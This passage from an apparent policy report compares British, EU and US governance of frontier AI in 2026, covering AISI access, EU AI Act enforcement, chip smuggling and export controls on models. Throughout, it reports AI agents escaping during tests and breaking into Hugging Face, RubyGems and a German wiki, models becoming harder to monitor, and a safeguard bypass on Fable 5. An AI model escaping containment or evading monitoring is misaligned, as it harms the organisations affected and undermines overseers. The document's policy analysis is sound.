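Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model specialised in cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI.

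Anthropic has not publicly explained why it left AISI out. It said in its launch announcement only that the model was available to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later told a parliamentary committee chair that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access at the time of release. This makes it less likely that Anthropic singled out AISI, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic limited access to US organisations.

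Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for the restriction, but nobody had confirmed it, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting. The US government had already intervened in access to an earlier model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that after the government imposed export controls on that model in June, the company restored access for some American organisations only once the government had approved it.

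The suspicion gained support three weeks later, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior American official defended the request by saying "they're American companies", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

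The voluntary arrangement had been producing results until then and has not collapsed. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September, although OpenAI rates that model's cyber abilities as "critical". AISI had also examined Mythos 5 and published findings on what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour", according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. There is no sign that Mythos 5.1 has done damage that a British test would have prevented.

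Still, the problem in this episode was almost entirely that AISI lacked the necessary powers. It had the expertise to test frontier models and wanted to do so. Anthropic broke no British rule by withholding this one, and a larger budget would not have given AISI access. AISI also cannot block the release of a model it does test.

A new statute might not have been enough either. The usual approach is to make testing a condition of sale, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain. Parliament could bar a developer from selling any of its models there unless AISI can test all of them. If the US government then forbade a developer to hand over a model, the developer would have to break American law or leave the British market. And even if a model is not available in Britain, someone elsewhere can use it to attack British computers.

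### The state of legislation

The governing Labour Party promised in its election manifesto to ensure that companies develop and use frontier models safely. In autumn 2025 a witness complained to Parliament's human rights inquiry that the consultation on the promised bill was late and that the government had said the bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's". Mondaq reported that there was still no consultation a year later. By then OpenAI was also arguing that Britain needed AI-specific rules, with AISI in a central role.

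Part of the delay reportedly comes from disagreement inside the government over how far the rules should go and which risks they should address (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Eastern Eye, *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*). The government also said it would examine how to identify and report near misses.

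A second parliamentary committee made the same point on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The missing safeguards include legal powers to access models, compulsory incident reporting and any power to stop unsafe development. Developers had assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each applied its own safety threshold and judged for itself whether its models met that threshold.

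None of the ten gaps is a shortage of money or staff, the opposite of what Stephenson had said about discrimination. The difference is mostly because this committee was concerned with frontier models, for which there is little British law to enforce. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a separate regulator that could pause risky training or prohibit a release, with AISI supplying the technical evidence.

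On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough as AI improves, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). He announced a Cabinet committee on AI and called for an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they manage risks. But in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he only asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with testing.

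By early December the government had not put an AI bill before Parliament. The two committees want different things from a bill, and one confined to frontier models could satisfy the second committee without helping the first. It might give a regulator the right to inspect future models like Mythos, but it would not fund cases like the Uber Eats driver's.

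## The European Union's AI Act: new rules and a new enforcer

The European Union (EU) already has much of what the two British committees want. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents and lets the AI Office inspect those models and restrict their sale. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. If AI is hard to govern mainly because legislators haven't written rules for it, Europe should be one of the first places where governing it gets easier.

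### Product-safety law with a later layer

The Commission proposed the act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and it entered into force in August 2024. As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), legislators modelled much of it on EU product-safety law and sorted AI systems by their intended uses and risks. The act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It classes other systems as high-risk, including software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or forms part of a medical device. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. Most providers of hiring or credit software will make that assessment themselves, without prior approval from a public body. The requirements still bind the vendor, unlike those of New York's Local Law 144.

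Sorting AI by intended use works poorly for a model that can both draft a contract and write malware, so late in the negotiations legislators added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many products. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can also designate smaller models, according to *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024). These providers must test their models, partly by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The risks include loss of control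 and cyberattacks, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* notes.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains in more detail how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed.

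According to Mondaq, the AI Office can first demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself. It can then order the provider to make changes or restrict the model's availability in the EU. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, including for ignoring a request for information.

The percentage-based maximum is higher than the fixed one for any company with more than €500 million in turnover. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum penalty is €600 million, compared with $1 million under California's SB 53, so enforcement effort matters much more in Europe.

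### Models that are not for sale

The main dispute about the act's design is whether it covers models that a company never meant to release, like the internal prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face.

Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues that internal research models and testing before release generally fall outside the act. There are good grounds for this reading, because the act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that the act is "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing something on the market. Gori sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

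The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. Its 2025 guidelines, which show how it means to enforce the act but do not bind the EU's courts, describe the lifecycle the same way. The act's text also gives this reading some support. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* points out that Article 55, which sets the duties for models with systemic risk, covers risks from developing them.

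A Commission official has also argued more narrowly that the act can apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which supports the argument a little, although OpenAI had not planned a real-world test. But this would be a poor basis for preventing the next escape, because developers have to take precautions before a test begins, when on this argument the act does not yet apply.

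Signatories of the Code of Practice have promised to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk becomes unacceptable. These promises do not settle the dispute. The code only describes a way to comply with the act, so it cannot extend the act to models that legislators left out.

An exemption for work done before release may apply differently to the two models behind the attack. One was OpenAI's flagship, Sol, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If OpenAI was already offering Sol in Europe, the exemption is hard to apply to it. The prototype is the harder case for the Commission, because testing a model that will never be sold does not precede a release.

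The EU's Court of Justice could settle the question without new legislation, so the act's design has not yet failed on this point. If the court agreed with Huijts, the act would clearly have a design mismatch.

Even if the Commission won, some of its powers would be of little use. Withdrawing a model from the EU market would achieve nothing if nobody there could buy it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model in question and moved to another. Pandit wants regulators to clarify which precautions they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. A large fine would still hurt a developer, whether or not the model was for sale.

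### Rules drafted before agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents remain difficult to regulate under the act after release. In their view, the act assumes, without saying so, that a system has clear boundaries when a company starts using it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a distinct role. They think these assumptions are workable for many conventional AI systems but fail for software that plans and acts on its own.

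Gardhouse and colleagues open with the example of an office vending machine that Anthropic's model Claude ran in 2025. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to what employees wanted, but it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to people who asked. It also offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried a later version, the machine lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. These failures built up over a long series of decisions, and Gardhouse and colleagues find that the act's measures of performance, such as accuracy and consistency, are poorly suited to such a system.

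Agents also fit awkwardly into the high-risk category, which depends mostly on what a system is for. An AI office assistant might both order stationery and rank job applicants. Only ranking applicants is on the high-risk list, and the assistant's maker may not have intended that use. If the assistant runs on a model with systemic risk, the model's developer also has duties but may know little about how an employer uses the assistant.

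Gardhouse and colleagues find relatively little about deliberate misuse in the act, but extensive requirements in the Code of Practice. Meta, which has not signed the code, must still meet the act's general duties but may do so by other means. Gardhouse and colleagues also criticise the division of enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office, which can delay action. The EU has since reduced that problem. According to Mondaq, the AI Office now oversees AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and systems inside very large platforms and search engines. National authorities usually still oversee agents that start-ups build on somebody else's model.

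Their list includes governments' shortage of technical expertise, which money and hiring would reduce, so not everything on it is a design mismatch. Their analysis mainly covers the act's text and the institutions, because the authorities have hardly begun to apply the act to AI agents.

### A year of duties without powers

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Legislators included the one-year delay to give companies time to adapt. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in Europe, describes supervision during that year as very cooperative.

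The break-in happened three weeks before the year ended. Even if the act covered OpenAI's test, the AI Office could do little more then than ask questions. More staff would not have helped, so for that year the act had a design flaw that legislators had chosen. The duties already applied in July, so a fine now would not necessarily punish conduct that was lawful at the time. OpenAI's lawyers might still argue that the Commission cannot use its new powers on earlier events.

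Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post", according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article by 高 (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The complaint is embarrassing for Brussels, but OpenAI disclosed the break-in so quickly that a faster formal report would have helped the EU as little as it would have helped California.

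Since August 2025 the act has required providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Unlike SB 53, it probably did cover the break-in: Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Two other incidents from the same months show how uncertain the duty is:

- OpenAI filed no formal report on the May attack on RubyGems, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.
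- Between May and July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for software developers as a noticeboard. Researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI did report this, but the Commission would not say when, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out.

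The Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki episode does not clearly fit either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The Commission could reduce this uncertainty without new legislation by publishing guidance on what counts as serious harm. It could also open a case over RubyGems and let the courts decide.

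Clearer thresholds would still miss some incidents. In November Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A developer cannot report an escape it has not noticed, so a reporting duty works only if developers also have to monitor their tests. Whether the act requires such monitoring depends on the same dispute over models not yet on the market.

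### From requests to investigations

The unit that evaluates models for the AI Office had 36 people when the new powers took effect, according to Stan. The whole office had 145, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, a Commission official told Soares. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

Whether 36 evaluators are too few depends on how the AI Office uses them. If it divided them evenly among a dozen leading developers, each developer would have three. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Evaluating one of those models thoroughly is hard even for its developer, so the office will rely heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament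 ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its new powers, on 29 August 2026 according to Mondaq or 24 August according to Mätzler. It required developers of some of the most advanced models to answer questions about security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies about copyright and their failure to publish summaries of their training data.

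The summer's incidents took longer to deal with. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had got into three organisations' systems during testing, voluntarily handed over some documents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 9 October the Commission's panel of scientific advisers held a special meeting on loss of control and on how well developers can still monitor their models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

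On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November, KultureGeek reports.

The Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This suggests the Commission will rely on its broad reading of the act, and the investigations could then lead to the court ruling needed to settle the dispute. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic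 replies as probes loom* on 6 December that, officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

The AI Office has not yet found a breach, ordered a change or imposed a fine over the escapes. Four months is a short time for a regulator with new powers and an untested law, though California's attorney general filed a lawsuit about four months after OpenAI's admission. If the replies reveal clear violations and the Commission does not act on them, that will be evidence of non-enforcement.

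Politics could be the reason. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Investigating two leading American AI developers could provoke him again. But dropping the cases would not by itself show that the Commission had given in, because the research exemption gives it a respectable legal reason to drop them.

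### Postponing the high-risk rules

The high-risk rules, the oldest part of the act's design, will be among the last to apply. In July 2026 the EU amended the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect six days before the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring were due to begin. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the new timetable.

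| Part of the act | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to fine providers of those models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |
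| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images | None | December 2026 |

The amending regulation gives two reasons for the delay. European technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to meet the requirements, were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce them. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point for enforcement, according to 高, although the deadline was August 2025. If the requirements had applied on time, careful companies would have had to pay to comply with them before they were fully specified, while other companies in many countries could have ignored them at little risk.

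Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* that Commissioner Virkkunen opposed a delay in September 2025 and said that the standards must be ready and the national authorities in place. Virkkunen had also warned that delays could undermine legal certainty. The Commission nevertheless proposed a delay in November.

The delay may also have lasting effects, because it gives vendors 16 more months to launch high-risk systems before the rules begin. A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, though a separate provision covers systems meant for public authorities. Hiring software launched in 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years.

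Postponement also protects governments that missed their deadline from the consequences. Legislators tried to limit the damage by setting fixed new dates that apply whether or not the standards are ready. That gives companies and governments a reason to prepare, but if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027.

Even an inspector with unlimited time and money could not apply the high-risk rules to hiring software until December 2027. Harm before then would therefore count as design mismatch, although discrimination and data protection law still apply. But the mismatch resulted partly from non-enforcement. Member states were already legally required to name their authorities, and seven months after the deadline 19 of them had not reported a contact point. The late standards are closer to a design flaw, because legislators had set a date that depended on technical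 committees finishing their work.

Legislators openly made a political choice to change the dates and gave two official reasons. Neither was that technology had outrun the rules, so the pacing problem explains little of the delay.

### Grok and the ban that followed

The Commission applied an older digital law to one AI harm before the AI Act had a rule for it. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce certain risks from their services. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation under that law into the social network X, after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared there. The investigation concerned X's AI tool, Grok, according to Help Net Security. The Commission needed no new power, because the duty applies whatever technology creates the risks.

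That duty does not cover a small app that turns a classmate's photograph into a nude, however much harm it does, because the app is not a very large platform. Huijts adds that the law applies only in a limited way to a model that a company uses only internally. In early September the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026). OpenAI must now manage certain risks from ChatGPT, but on Huijts's reading the designation would not cover the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

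The 2026 amendments filled part of this gap. Since 2 December, it has been illegal in the EU to sell or use an AI system that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*. Individuals can complain to the authorities or enforce the ban in court, which gives victims another route if an authority is slow.

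On the day the ban began, the Commission again used the Digital Services Act, asking Google, Apple and Meta how they keep "nudification" apps from spreading through their app stores, search results and social networks. The older law lets the Commission put pressure on a few large distributors, while the ban applies to the apps themselves, wherever people find them. If the apps disappear from the big stores but stay available on their own websites, national authorities, which many governments were late to set up, will be largely responsible for stopping them.

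## US export controls: one statute applied to chips and to models

The comparisons so far have involved different agencies and different laws, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. US export controls come closer to holding the agency constant. Since 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to try to keep advanced AI chips out of China. For 19 days in the summer of 2026, it used the same act to restrict two AI models.

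### How export controls work

The bureau keeps a list of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. A company needs a licence to send a listed item to certain countries or buyers. The control still applies after the item leaves the United States, so a Malaysian firm that lawfully buys a listed American chip still needs a licence to sell it on to China. The bureau also blacklists particular foreign buyers.

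Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States legally counts as an export to that person's home country. The bureau can also immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company, without the usual public consultation, by sending it an "is informed" letter.

Officials can check whether a buyer has kept its promises by visiting and looking for the goods, a procedure called an end-use check. The act allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is larger. Wilful violators can go to prison for up to 20 years.

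### How many chips get through

The controls suit chips fairly well. A chip is a physical object with a measurable speed, and an American company, Nvidia, designs most of the best ones. In October 2022 the bureau began requiring licences to send the most advanced chips to China, and it extended the rule a year later, but large numbers have still reached China.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a 90 percent range of 20,000 to 800,000. Part of the evidence came from Chinese online marketplaces, where CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock that sellers claimed implied a total of around 100,000 chips, though the researchers considered these figures patchy and probably unreliable.

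*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a later, higher estimate that covers two years. It estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI reached this figure by blending two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing from legitimate supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced that total to allow for false allegations and scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by how much each sold, and added an allowance for buyers who don't use a dealer. The median was about 530,000 for the first estimate and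 700,000 for the second.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. If the alleged cases were all genuine and made up 80 percent of the trade, the total would be about 350,000. If they made up 10 percent, it would be 2.8 million.

Two suspected schemes also account for nearly nine-tenths of the missing chips in the exporters' count. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Super Micro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could later locate about 86,000. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, and the missing chips may have some other explanation. The figures from the Chinese end aren't a fully independent check on the earlier study either, because Epoch AI took much of the method behind them from CNAS.

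China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Trade statistics often differ for innocent reasons, but a gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling.

### What more inspectors could catch

Many of the known smuggling methods are crude enough for a careful inspector to discover. According to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*, Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to accept inspections, but the inspectors are often local sales staff at Nvidia or Super Micro, who have an incentive to keep selling. In the Super Micro case, the smugglers allegedly showed American inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. Some buyers made little effort to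 hide, and C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to trace restricted chips to universities and research institutes.

The Megaspeed investigation suggests that modest effort can have quick results. Commerce officials began investigating the company in 2024, after their monitoring systems flagged suspicious activity. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Also in June, American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. None of this required a new law, and officials could have asked for the records a year earlier.

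By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. The month before, federal agents had arrested a Californian business owner over servers worth more than $300 million (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). Prosecutors have also subpoenaed Nvidia, which they regard as a witness (The Straits Times, *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers in December that the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

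The penalties are large enough for this effort to matter. In one case on Epoch AI's list, a broker's chips cost about $180 million and resold for about $230 million, a gain of $50 million. A fine of twice the purchase price would be $360 million, so by the deterrence condition the fine alone would deter the trade if the chance of paying it exceeded 50/360, or about 14 percent. In another case, chips that cost $50 million resold for $103 million, so the chance would have to exceed 53 percent. Epoch AI guesses that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of the diverted computing power, and only some of those cases end in a penalty. The threat of prison makes deterrence easier, but a shell company abroad may never pay a fine, so deterrence depends on foreign police as well as American prosecutors.

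The bureau has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet as of July 2026, it had not added anyone to its blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Blacklisting a company costs far less than inspecting data centres across Southeast Asia, so a lack of money is a poor explanation for the pause.

Part of the weakness lies in the regulations rather than their enforcement. Sellers could ship advanced chips to much of Southeast Asia without the restrictions that apply to China, so the bureau often had no licence application to examine before the chips left. The CNAS paper drafts a rule requiring companies to notify the bureau of chip exports. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, proposes certified distributors and shipments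 that officials can track. In late 2026 the Commerce Department said that advanced-chip shipments to five countries would need licences, with an exception for American-headquartered companies, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The bureau can make many such changes itself under the 2018 act, so a gap in its regulations may reflect its own inaction more than a fault in the act.

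The government has also deliberately loosened the rule. In January 2026 the bureau began considering licences to sell China chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so lawful sales on that scale would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled by the end of 2025. Smuggling might then fall without better enforcement, and China would have more computing power than before.

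### Chips that never cross a border

Better inspections would not stop a Chinese company from renting advanced chips in a Malaysian data centre and using them over the internet. Epoch AI left such rentals out of its estimate because US rules generally permit them, subject to restrictions on end use and checks against sanctions lists.

Part of the reason is that the bureau issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 advising companies that giving a customer remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the bureau's authority to remote use, but the bill was still pending that summer.

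This is a coverage gap, and it limits what enforcement against smuggling can achieve. If inspectors made smuggling harder, some buyers would rent chips abroad instead, and China's access to computing power might fall much less than the number of smuggled chips. Still, a supplier can cut off access to a rented chip, but can hardly do so once a chip is in a Chinese laboratory.

Some critics doubt that even well-enforced chip controls would work. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, calls the controls a cautionary tale because the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed as they tightened. It cites the rise of Chinese models with downloadable weights from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to different models, to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. But Chinese developers smuggled and rented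 chips throughout that period, so the record can't show what strict controls would have done. Market share is also a poor measure of computing power, since customers may choose a model because it is cheap.

### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department took a much broader view of remote access. That afternoon, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

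Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The 2018 act allows interim controls on "emerging or foundational" technologies essential to national security. The bureau's regulations also let it require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models would reach such users.

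Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that "is informed" letters are fairly routine in the chip trade, where they usually concern particular buyers and often precede a public rule. This letter applied to every foreigner in the world. In it, the department treated a model itself as a controlled item for the first time, and relied on the power over remote access that the pending bill was supposed to create. A rule issued in the last days of the Biden administration had covered only models' weights, and the Trump administration had abandoned it as burdensome to business.

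Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, thinks the order's legal authority is plausible. A model's weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would mainly have affected the company's foreign staff. Alternatively, some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they help someone carry out a cyberattack. On that theory, a ban on all foreign use makes sense only if Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers.

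Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the flaw made the model usable as a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow trick that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

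Nobody outside the government can settle the dispute, because officials have not published their evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was "based on our evaluation" of the risks, but that a different part of the Commerce Department assesses such risks. That part, a testing centre, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its findings, according to El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*. The bureau could switch off a model within hours, but it depended on this small and unsettled office to judge whether the model was dangerous.

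The government and Anthropic ended the episode through negotiation. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let named organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Because they negotiated these terms privately, the next developer has no published standard to follow.

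An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department has since lifted the controls, so a court may never decide the question.

### Voluntary testing and licensing in practice

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed a milder executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The section on testing says explicitly that it does not authorise any compulsory licensing or prior approval.

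Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration has in effect created a licensing system. Conner notes that after Anthropic lost its models, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration reportedly cleared a broad release on 8 July. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with different politics, reached much the same conclusion on the day of the limited launch.

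Kessler came close to confirming it. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's procedure. Still, this isn't quite prior approval, since no rule forbids a release without consent. Developers cooperate because of what happened to Anthropic, and nobody knows whether the bureau would do it again or whether a court would allow it.

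Officials finished the framework by their August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had read it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). A public records lawsuit then produced 132 pages that revealed very little (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published in Lawfare in October, listed basic questions that were still unanswered: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question directly affects Britain's AI Security Institute, because the White House reportedly asked developers to keep the institute waiting.

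By then the administration seemed to have changed direction. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a one-page accord that Trump described as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised internal controls and outside audits. At a December meeting they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Congress passed no law on the subject between the June order and the September accord.

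### The case for using an old power

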